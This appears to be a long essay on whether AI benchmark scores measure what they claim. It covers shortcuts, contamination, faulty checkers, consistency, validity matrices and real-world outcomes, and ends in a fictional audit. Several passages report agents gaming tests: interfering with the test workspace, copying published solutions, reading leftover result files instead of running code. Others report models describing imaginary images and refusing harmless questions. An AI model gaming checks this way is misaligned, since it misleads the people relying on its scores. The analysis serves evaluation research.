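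The format of the options also affects whether a model can answer without seeing the question. On LEXam, another collection of legal exam questions, hiding the question reduced accuracy to chance. Its options look like "i and iii", which mean nothing without the statements in the question.

Another remedy is to pool the options from several questions, so that a model has to find each answer in a longer list. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), this lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 88.7% to 81.2%. Gemma 4 26B, a weaker model, fell from 51.1% to 37.6%. Much of the drop comes from losing lucky guesses. If Gemma knew the answers to 35% of the questions and guessed the rest from four options, it would score 51%. Without the lucky guesses it would score 35%, close to its pooled score. The same calculation for Gemini gives 85% without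 lucky guesses, so the remaining drop of about four points would come from some other effect of the pooled format.

### Answering without the image

Medical image questions usually combine a picture, such as an X-ray, with a description of the patient and a list of options. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid different parts of 7,706 such questions from six collections. They also built a set of 1,000 questions and tried to remove the shortcuts from it. The table shows average accuracy.

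| What the models saw | Six collections | Shortcuts reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

Giving the models the image raised accuracy on the original questions by less than nine points, though that doesn't prove they ignored it. Wang and colleagues edited out particular clues to test whether they affected the answers. In 306 questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and removing this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. The models switched mainly to the wrong options that had been edited, which suggests that length had influenced their choices, although the new wording may also have made those options more plausible.

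The last column is hard to interpret. If the text held no clues to the answer, models without the image should score near chance, which was 20% in one of the source collections. A score of 5.2% suggests that the selection favoured questions whose text points to a wrong answer, or that the models often failed to give an answer. Even when given everything, they scored only 26.6%. The researchers classified 70 errors and attributed 29 to faults in the questions or data. A low score on this set is therefore weak evidence that a model can't read medical images.

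Stronger models also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, and four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, with the medical benchmarks towards the upper end. That ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scored 50% with images and guessed at random among four options without them would keep half its accuracy.

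They also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, without giving it the images. On questions held back for testing, it beat every leading model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The model never saw an X-ray, so a high score on ReXVQA is not enough to show that a model can read one.

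The instructions given to a model affect its score on this test. In Asadi and colleagues' study, models scored higher when nobody mentioned that the image was missing than when they were told to guess. When nobody mentioned it, they often described an imaginary image. A developer who asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how well a model can score without the image. Refusals can also hide the shortcut. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Without it, most models still beat the 20% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer. Refusing was sensible, but a refusal doesn't show whether the text gives the answer away, so refusals need to be counted separately.

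Swapping the image is more informative than removing it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 55.3%, against 58.2% to 68.8% for three models that saw the X-rays. When one of the three, Qwen3-VL-32B, saw X-rays with the opposite finding instead, it changed its answer only 48% of the time. A model that relied on the image should have changed it nearly every time. The swap test uses the same idea as sensitivity for edited summaries.

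### Questions the model has seen before

A model can also answer correctly without the skill if its training data contained the test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. To check GSM8K for contamination, researchers wrote new questions and, in 2024, also turned the original problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Contamination is now a concern for much harder tests too, especially in coding, where the tasks often come from public software projects with public solutions.

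SWE-bench Verified gives a model descriptions of 500 faults in real software and runs hidden tests on its changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 prompted three models from different companies about the tasks. In some cases, each model could reproduce the original programmers' fix or details of the task's wording. GPT-5 had been given the fixes and its prompts might have contained hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for them. The experiment shows that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

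GPT-5.2's passes on 31 tasks are more informative, because OpenAI considered those tasks almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included a reference to the release notes that introduced it. A skilled programmer who had never seen those notes would probably fail, so a pass on such a task is better evidence of memory than of skill.

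Changing a familiar question can expose memorised answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on new questions that are easy for most people. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. The figure is approximate because a judge model sorted the errors. The best models gave few wrong answers of any kind.

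Results on new tasks can also support the claim that a high score reflects the skill. CORE-Bench gives an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) the code and data from a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 agents averaged 94% on a corrected version of the test and 91% on 19 other tasks, drawn mostly from new fields such as physics and engineering. That difference is less than one task. Nineteen tasks can't rule out a somewhat larger drop, but if the agents had mainly learned the quirks of the original tasks, they should have done much worse on the new ones.

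When scores fall on fresh questions, those questions may be harder than the originals. A developer can check this by giving both sets to people, or to a model trained before either set was published. If their scores fall by the same amount, memorization is probably not the explanation.

### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that takes no action on the airline part of τ-bench, a customer service test. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In those tasks, the right outcome is that nothing changes, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes.

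If scores are rescaled so that doing nothing earns 0% and passing every task earns 100%, the GPT-4o agent scores slightly below zero, and an agent that passed 80% of the tasks would score 68%. Deleting the impossible requests would be a mistake, because recognising them is part of the job. A developer could instead pair each one with a nearly identical request that the rules allow and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, so that an agent that does nothing would score zero.

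Zhu and colleagues set out two conditions for a valid agent test. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the checker reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The airline test lacks task validity, while a coding test that accepts an incomplete repair lacks outcome validity.

Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. But "if and only if" is a very strict standard, and some failures to meet it have much smaller effects. In WebArena, a test of using websites, faulty text matching raised scores by only 5.2%.

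Testing a checker with an agent that does nothing won't reveal every weakness. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks, originally ran its tests in the same workspace that the agent had used, so an agent could pass by interfering with that workspace instead of repairing the software. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) copies only the agent's patch to a clean workspace for testing. It also repairs or removes 480 of the tasks. On the 642 that remain, an empty patch always fails and the original programmers' fix always passes.

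Those two checks take little effort, and any coding test should pass them, but they don't show that the tests catch incomplete work. In one task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the agent had to add code for storing and retrieving data, but the tests covered only what happened when something went wrong, so code that stored nothing would pass. To catch such gaps, a developer needs to submit partial repairs as well as empty ones.

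Dan and colleagues also restricted internet access. In an earlier run, a leading model had copied published solutions for 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked the site that hosted those solutions, the model still passed 237 of the 351 tasks. It therefore hadn't needed to copy for about two-thirds of them, but nobody could have identified the other third from its original score.

After these repairs, Claude Opus 5 still passed 99.4% of the tasks, and 98% of the 51 hardest. This is good evidence that its high score doesn't depend on the known shortcuts. However, the researchers found some of the faulty tasks by examining failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the tasks those models failed received extra scrutiny. Engineers reviewed every suspected fault, and a GPT-5.6 model scored only 95.5%, so any resulting advantage is probably small. Passing the tests doesn't establish that the projects'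 maintainers would accept the code.

Some shortcuts appear only in the logs of capable agents. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents could pass 20 tasks in the 45-task version of CORE-Bench by shortcuts, such as reading results left in the files instead of running the code. An agent that did nothing would have failed those tasks, and weaker agents had rarely got far enough to notice the files. The logs of successful runs are therefore worth reading as well as those of failed ones. Language models can help with such audits. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated check of 50 bioinformatics tasks that cost less than $15.

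### When the key is wrong

A faulty answer key or checker can also make a capable system look weak. Messick called this construct-irrelevant difficulty, and it was the more common problem in SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues classified 403 of the 480 tasks as having faults that can make correct solutions fail, and 56 as having faults that made them too easy. Many of the 403 involved routine repairs to the checking software, so not every one caused a model to lose marks for a correct solution.

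OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name would fail. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the faulty tasks amount to about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the missing 19% may have been due to faulty tasks rather than a lack of skill.

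OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's original tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others accepted incomplete work. The engineers and the automated review differed most over tests that accepted incomplete work. This was the engineers' most common verdict on 9.4% of all tasks, while the automated review found it in 4.1%.

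Exam questions have the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. The official answer to 16 of them was wrong or physically impossible, so a flawless physicist would score about 84%. A model could reach 100% only by giving the same 16 bad answers or by having seen the answer key, so a perfect score would be suspicious. The 99 questions were all text-only and needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam.

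Strict answer formats can also lower scores. A checker set to accept "0.5" may reject the equivalent "1/2". Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about the answer format lowered scores by 5.3%. Developers can address this by stating the required format in the task and having someone read a sample of the rejected answers. If the claimed capability includes following instructions, answers in the wrong format should still lose marks, but developers should report those failures separately from wrong answers.

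For agents, the surrounding software can matter even more. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% on the corrected CORE-Bench with one set of tools and instructions and 51.3% with another. Anyone who saw only the second score would badly underestimate the model.

### One right answer and sixteen

Even with a sound answer key and no shortcuts, a correct answer shows only that the system succeeded once, not that it succeeds reliably, as the definition of capability requires. If a system is right 97% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of giving five correct answers in a row is 0.97⁵, or 86%.

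Kelly and colleagues measured consistency on 136 groups of four similar questions. Each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers, and C(6, 4) is 15. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six gets 5 / 15, or one-third, for that question. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct, so one wrong answer in 24 attempts lowers a group's score from 1 to one-third.

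The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but they averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The five-in-a-row calculation gives a similar result only by coincidence. It illustrates why consistency is harder, but it doesn't reproduce this measure. If sixteen attempts were independent and each had a 97% chance of success, all sixteen would succeed only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. A question that a model always gets wrong makes only one group fail, however often the model repeats the error.

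Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions that it got right only sometimes. Asking several times and taking the most common answer could help only with the questions that a model sometimes got right.

The stricter measure also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Refusals accounted for 4.4 points of the larger gap. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. That is reasonable for a claim about dependable service, but less so for a claim about reasoning.

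The 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, but nobody asked them to answer all four versions four times, so we don't know whether they would beat the models on the stricter measure.

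Unreliable answers would matter less if systems could reliably flag their own errors. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly on CORE-Bench and collected a confidence rating from them after each attempt. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

How much consistency to require depends on the use. If a program can recognise a correct answer, as it can with a computer-checked proof, one success in 16 attempts may be enough. A doctor who receives one note per appointment needs that note to be right. To test for this reliability, the developer could make three harmless variations of each transcript, for example by changing the patient's name, and generate four notes from the original and from each variation. The score would be the share of transcripts for which all 16 notes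 give the right drug and dose. A system that got the drug or dose wrong in 1% of its notes, independently each time, would score about 85%.

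## Comparing the score with other measures and with results in use

Besides examining an evaluation on its own, a developer can compare its scores with other measures. For example, if a judge model's faithfulness marks for doctors' notes do measure faithfulness, they will roughly agree with doctors' own faithfulness marks, differ from the marks for fluency, and predict how often a doctor has to correct a note.

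### Two qualities, each marked in two ways

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table for making the first two of these comparisons. It needs at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. In this example, the traits are faithfulness and fluency, and the methods are marking by people and marking by a judge model. Both methods are applied to the same summaries, and each cell gives the correlation between two sets of marks. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely the marks would agree if the same raters marked the summaries again. All the numbers are invented.

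| | Faithfulness, people | Fluency, people | Faithfulness, judge | Fluency, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, people | (0.90) | | | |
| Fluency, people | 0.25 | (0.85) | | |
| Faithfulness, judge | 0.70 | 0.15 | (0.95) | |
| Fluency, judge | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.95) |

People's marks and the judge's marks for the same quality correlate at 0.70 and 0.65, which is evidence of convergent validity. For discriminant validity, these two correlations should also be higher than all the others outside the brackets, and they are. The judge's marks for faithfulness and fluency correlate at only 0.30, so they seem to measure two different things.

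A second judge might produce this matrix instead:

| | Faithfulness, people | Fluency, people | Faithfulness, judge | Fluency, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, people | (0.90) | | | |
| Fluency, people | 0.25 | (0.85) | | |
| Faithfulness, judge | 0.45 | 0.45 | (0.95) | |
| Fluency, judge | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 | (0.95) |

The judge's two sets of marks agree with each other (0.85) much better than either agrees with people's marks for the same quality (0.45 for faithfulness and 0.50 for fluency). Its faithfulness marks agree with people's fluency marks as closely as with people's faithfulness marks. Both sets of the judge's marks probably reflect a single overall assessment of each summary. A developer who had collected only faithfulness marks would have seen the 0.45 and might have concluded that the judge was a mediocre but usable measure of faithfulness.

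Noisy human marks can produce the same pattern even if the judge is good. Random error limits how strongly two sets of marks can correlate, and the limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between faithfulness and fluency in these summaries is 0.70, the judge measures both correctly with a reliability of 0.95, and people's marks have a reliability of only 0.40. The judge's marks and people's marks for the same quality can then correlate at no more than √(0.40 × 0.95), or 0.62, while the judge's marks for the two different qualities will correlate at 0.70 × 0.95, or 0.67. Because the error in the human marks causes this difference, it makes sense to check the reliabilities before concluding that the judge is at fault.

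The methods also have to differ enough for their agreement to be evidence that they measure the claimed capability. Two judge models trained on similar text may both give higher scores to polished prose, which could produce a high correlation between their scores.

### The matrix applied to summaries

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, built such matrices from SummEval, the collection of news summaries with expert ratings. One compares the experts' ratings with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which used G-Eval, a method in which the model works through written steps before it gives a mark. The correlations are Kendall's tau, calculated over 17 summarisation systems. The part shown here covers the experts' and GPT-4's ratings of faithfulness (SummEval's "consistency") and fluency. The figures in brackets show how consistent each measure was from one article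 to another.

| | Faithfulness, experts | Fluency, experts | Faithfulness, GPT-4 | Fluency, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, experts | (0.97) | | | |
| Fluency, experts | 0.57 | (0.97) | | |
| Faithfulness, GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.47 | (0.96) | |
| Fluency, GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 | (0.97) |

This pattern supports validity, clearly for faithfulness but only barely for fluency. Seventeen systems make 136 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair changes tau by about 0.015. The gap between 0.60 and 0.57 is therefore equivalent to reversing about two pairs, which could easily be chance.

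The results were much worse for coherence and relevance. GPT-4's marks for these two qualities correlated with each other at 0.90, while its agreement with the experts was 0.65 on coherence and 0.76 on relevance. Its coherence marks agreed more closely with the experts' fluency ratings (0.75) than with their coherence ratings.

The experts' ratings also didn't clearly separate coherence from relevance. Each expert's own ratings for the two qualities correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the agreement between different experts on either quality (0.69 to 0.81). Xiao and colleagues suspect that the experts were partly rating the same thing twice, and they warn that any measure trained or validated on these ratings could have the same problem. Another possible explanation is that systems that organise a summary well may also tend to choose its content well.

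A measure with a slightly lower correlation can be the better choice. SummaQA, which checks how well a question-answering program can fill in gaps using only the summary, produced scores that correlated with the experts' faithfulness ratings slightly less than GPT-4's did. But SummaQA responded only to faithfulness, so a high score is easier to interpret.

### One impression, several marks

Psychologists have known since at least 1920 about the halo effect, in which people who rate someone on several qualities let a general impression influence every rating. The judge models in Xiao and colleagues' study date from 2023, but later ones can show something similar.

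In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judge models compare chatbot replies to 500 difficult questions from Arena-Hard Auto. The judges gave separate marks for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. An evaluation that reports five marks this closely correlated measures little more than one that reports a single mark.

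These correlations all come from judge models, so they cover only one method in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Better chatbots may really be better on most of the criteria, and without human marks for comparison we can't tell how much of the 0.93 is due to a halo effect.

The link between the marks on the five criteria and the overall verdict was also weak. The marks explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, but listing five criteria in a judge's instructions evidently doesn't guarantee that its verdict depends on them.

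The best evidence on whether LLM judges show more halo than people comes from essay marking. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, points out that students who write good sentences often argue well too, so a raw correlation between scores on different criteria isn't enough to show halo. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality, each judge's harshness and each criterion's difficulty. Any correlation between the remaining errors on different criteria is then a sign of halo.

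When judge models and people marked the same essays on the same criteria, the judges did better on this measure, where lower is better. On one set of essays, the median judge scored 0.19 and the two human raters 0.36 and 0.47. On the other set, the median judge scored 0.37 and the human raters 0.53 and 0.59. The judges had looked worse in a first comparison that used different essays, in which 12 judge models averaged 0.26 on Brazilian essays and trained people averaged 0.15 on essays in English.

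Sunkavalli seems right to leave the question open. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model covered only people, so the measure depends heavily on who else is in the analysis. Developers should be wary of any claim that judges have "more halo than humans" unless both marked the same texts.

Marking each criterion in a separate request can reduce halo. When Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges do this, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests by default for the same reason, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that every extra criterion in a rubric gives the criteria more chances to interfere with one another. Separate requests may not change which system wins, though. In Feuer and colleagues' test, they changed the marks a lot but left the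 chatbots' ranking mostly unchanged.

The correlations in a matrix don't show whether a judge marks too high or too low. All 12 of Sunkavalli's judges correlated about equally with human totals (0.47 to 0.56), yet their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it on a 1,000-point scale. Correcting each judge's average with 100 human-marked essays reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. A judge could therefore have an excellent matrix even if the 4.80 it gave for faithfulness corresponded to a 4.2 from a doctor.

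### When rankings agree

If the claim is only that one model is better than another, the level of the score doesn't matter, and model judges do better. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took five benchmarks with known answers and removed any multiple-choice options. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared pairs of answers without seeing the answer key. Remeli and Hardt combined its choices into a ranking of the 10 to 27 models on each benchmark and compared this with the ranking by accuracy.

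On four of the five benchmarks, 6% to 9% of the pairs of models were in a different order, and the rank correlation was above 0.9. The exception was SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the comparisons put 20% of pairs in a different order. That was still better than when the same judge marked each answer right or wrong by itself, which put 38% of pairs in a different order.

Correcting for style and for a judge's preference for models from its own family hardly changed these rankings. The small effect of style is surprising because both answers were right or both were wrong in almost 60% of comparisons, and Remeli and Hardt found that repetition after the final answer strongly affected the judge's choice in those comparisons. The effect disappeared when only one answer was right.

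This is good convergent evidence, because an answer key and a judge model are very different methods. But the researchers had dropped models whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point, which makes agreement easier, and models that differ a lot in accuracy tend to differ in everything else too. A judge that scored only how competent an answer sounded might have ranked them in much the same order. To rule that out, we need to know whether the scores reflect anything more specific than general ability.

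### Capabilities or model size?

Factor analysis is the standard way to look for separate abilities behind a large number of scores. It assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors, plus an error for whatever is peculiar to that test:

score on task i = Lᵢ₁ × factor 1 + Lᵢ₂ × factor 2 + … + error

The weights L are called loadings. If models' algebra and geometry scores rise and fall together, and their history and geography scores also rise and fall together but independently of the first pair, the analysis will find two factors. The researcher then chooses names for them, such as "maths" and "general knowledge".

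With language models, the largest factor may look like general intelligence but mostly reflect size, counted in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models, using their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include counting objects, detecting sarcasm and working out who is lying. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, or 0.48 after adjusting for model size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared.

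Kearns then proposed a model in which size affects the capabilities and the capabilities affect the scores:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + everything else about the model

The proposal also allows for lucky guesses, and for scores that rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off as models grow. With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. The first had its highest loadings on simple counting and reading from lists, the second on tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third on keeping track of many steps.

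The curved relationship seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little help from the adjustment for size. When Kearns kept the curve and left out size, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The three factors therefore don't show that adjusting for size revealed three real capabilities. Including size did have some value, since it improved two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity.

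Kearns also tested whether the extracted capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, Kearns fitted a formula to data from the weaker 80% of models and used it to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's capabilities | 1.16 |
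| An earlier method that makes no allowance for measurement error | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Kearns's method beat the earlier one on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the average advantage came from a single task. Knowing how a model did on other tasks was much more useful than knowing its size, so the scores must contain information about something besides size.

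The data are also limited, because all 19 tasks are multiple-choice questions from one benchmark and the 4,395 models share only 64 architectures. Many of the models are presumably variants of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would. Companies also rarely publish the size of their leading models, which makes the method hard to apply to the systems that people most want to evaluate.

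Model size is a cause of ability and need not be a rival explanation for it, as Kearns partly concedes. If a bigger model reasons better because it is bigger, its high reasoning score is still correct. But when every score rises with size, a high score on a "reasoning" test is not evidence of reasoning in particular. Comparing models of about the same size is a simple way to look for something more specific, if their sizes are known.

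### A network of expected relations

In factor analysis, researchers find patterns first and then name them. Freiesleben proposes that researchers instead write down the expected relations before they build the benchmark. The worked example is reasoning, and it starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a logical argument, are at the bottom. Broad capabilities, such as reasoning and working memory, are in the middle. At the top is a general factor that explains why the capabilities tend to correlate.

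The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the network. Reasoning should consist of certain tasks, correlate positively with working memory, and have no correlation with emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task, and check that it agrees with independent benchmarks for the same task.
3. Calculate each model's reasoning score as a weighted average of its task scores, and check whether the correlations with other capabilities are as expected.
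4. If they are not, revise the benchmarks or the network, and repeat.

In the first step, the prediction about emotional intelligence is a much harder test than the one about working memory. Almost any two benchmarks correlate positively across models of different sizes, so the link between reasoning and working memory will probably appear even if both benchmarks are poor, and the prediction of no correlation with emotional intelligence will probably fail unless the researcher adjusts for size. In Kearns's data, a few pairs of tasks had slightly negative correlations after that adjustment, so a prediction of no correlation could succeed.

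Kearns doubts that researchers should start from human psychology, because a language model, unlike a person, has a known number of parameters that predicts its scores, and its training data can contain the test. An earlier study that Kearns describes gives some evidence for this doubt. Ilić and Gignac sorted benchmark tasks into categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and tried to fit that structure to the scores of 591 language models. They couldn't get an acceptable fit and ended up with two factors, one of which affected every test.

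That failure might be the fault of the theory or of the benchmarks, which nobody designed to fit the theory. But if researchers heavily revise the human network to suit language models, as Freiesleben allows, they will have a well-tested construct that no longer matches what readers understand by "reasoning". It would be more honest to give that construct another name.

For summarisation, the network of predicted relations between measures can be much simpler. Among models of similar size, those that score high on coverage should also do better at answering questions about long documents, and should have a smaller advantage in arithmetic. A developer could check this in an afternoon using published scores.

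### Predicting what happens in use

Tests can agree perfectly with one another without predicting any outcome that people care about. Criterion validity requires comparing scores with an outcome outside the test, measured at the same time or later. In Freiesleben's example, a company uses reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, so the scores should correlate with how well models do that task.

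Few studies compare language models' scores with results in use, because this requires real users or experienced professionals. One of the largest is *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) by Bean, Payne and colleagues. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally choose.

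When given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The people using the models did no better than those who used their own sources.

The models had more information when they were tested alone, because they saw the whole description. Participants often left out important details, and they didn't always adopt a model's correct suggestions. The 94.9% figure is still evidence that the models could recognise these conditions from a complete description, but it was badly misleading as evidence that the public would make better decisions with a model's help.

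Participants were also acting out an illness they didn't have. Someone with real chest pain can answer questions about it and has a strong reason to mention everything, so the gap might be smaller in real life. It might also be larger, since frightened people don't always explain themselves well.

*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, compares test results with human review of the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged that none of it was ready to merge (add to the project) without further work. The usual problems were missing tests and documentation and poor code quality. The sample was small, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

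In a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainers also rejected some human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and METR's estimate allows for this inconsistency.

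Passing the tests is thus some evidence of acceptable work, but much weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. Part of the gap between the pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate arises because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer whose patch is rejected reads the comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers accepted more work from later agents than from earlier ones, so the benchmark may still have been a reasonable guide to which agent was better.

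High scores on biology benchmarks had raised the concern that models could give beginners advanced laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. In the group with models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the full set of core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the other group.

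The trial had so few successes that it would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' combined estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one. The trial does show that access to these models, despite their benchmark scores, did not make most beginners competent laboratory workers, perhaps because much of the difficulty lay in practical skills that written answers can't supply.

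All four studies used models that are now at least a year old, and newer ones score much higher on the benchmarks, so the 34.5% can't be assumed to apply to current medical chatbots. A model that prompts users for missing symptoms, for instance, might remove much of the problem that Bean, Payne and colleagues found. Testing this would require repeating the study with people, because the simulated patients they also tried did not predict how real users would fail.

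Benchmarks also become less useful for predicting results in use as scores approach the maximum. If every leading model passes nearly all the tests, as Claude Opus 5 does on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the scores can't predict which model's code a maintainer will prefer. Similarly, the medical study included only three models, too few to show whether users make better decisions with models that have higher benchmark scores.

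Studies of real use take months, so by the time one appears, the developer will usually have a newer system. The old result can still be useful if the old system is run through the current evaluation and compared with the new one. If doctors had to correct a fifth of the old system's notes and the new system scores about the same, there is little reason to expect fewer corrections. If the new system scores much better, a small trial with a few doctors and a few hundred notes can show whether corrections have fallen as well.

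## A summarisation evaluation audited from start to finish

The following audit and its numbers are fictional. A developer has built a system that summarises news for busy professionals, and tests it on 200 news articles. A judge model reads each summary with its article and gives the summary one overall mark from 1 to 10. The developer claims that a mean mark of 9 shows that the system summarises reliably for busy professionals, and the system scores 9.1.

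### What the first results rule out

An auditor runs three no-skill baselines through the same evaluation. One copies the article's opening sentences, and another copies the whole article. The third is a language model that sees only the headline and invents a fluent summary.

| System | Mean mark |
|---|---|
| The developer's system | 9.1 |
| Fluent summary with fabricated facts | 8.6 |
| Whole article | 7.4 |
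| Opening sentences | 6.8 |

The developer's system scores 2.3 points higher than the article's opening sentences, so copying the opening can't explain its score. Rewriting the opening in smoother prose still could, if the judge rewards polish. The marks don't measure how well a system condenses, because returning the whole article, which doesn't help someone with no time to read it, still gets a respectable 7.4.

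The strongest evidence against the evaluation is that the model that made things up scored 8.6, higher than the two programs that copied every sentence from the article. The developer's system may be perfectly accurate, but its 9.1 is hardly any evidence of that if fabrication lowers a score by only half a point.

The auditor then edits the system's summaries and has the judge mark them again. The mark stays the same after 186 of 200 surface edits, such as changes of format or word order. It changes after only 70 of 200 content edits, which introduce an error or remove the main point. Invariance is therefore 0.93 and sensitivity 0.35, close to the averages that Chen and colleagues measured for seven real judges. The high invariance makes it unlikely that the 9.1 was due to tidy formatting, but the judge missed 65% of the content edits.

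There is no point in testing the system further with this judge. The evaluation needs repair first.

### Repairing the evaluation

The auditor makes five changes:

- **Length budget.** Summaries can have at most 100 words, and a longer one gets a main score of no more than 3.
- **Source-checked claims.** The judge splits each summary into single claims and checks each one against the source.
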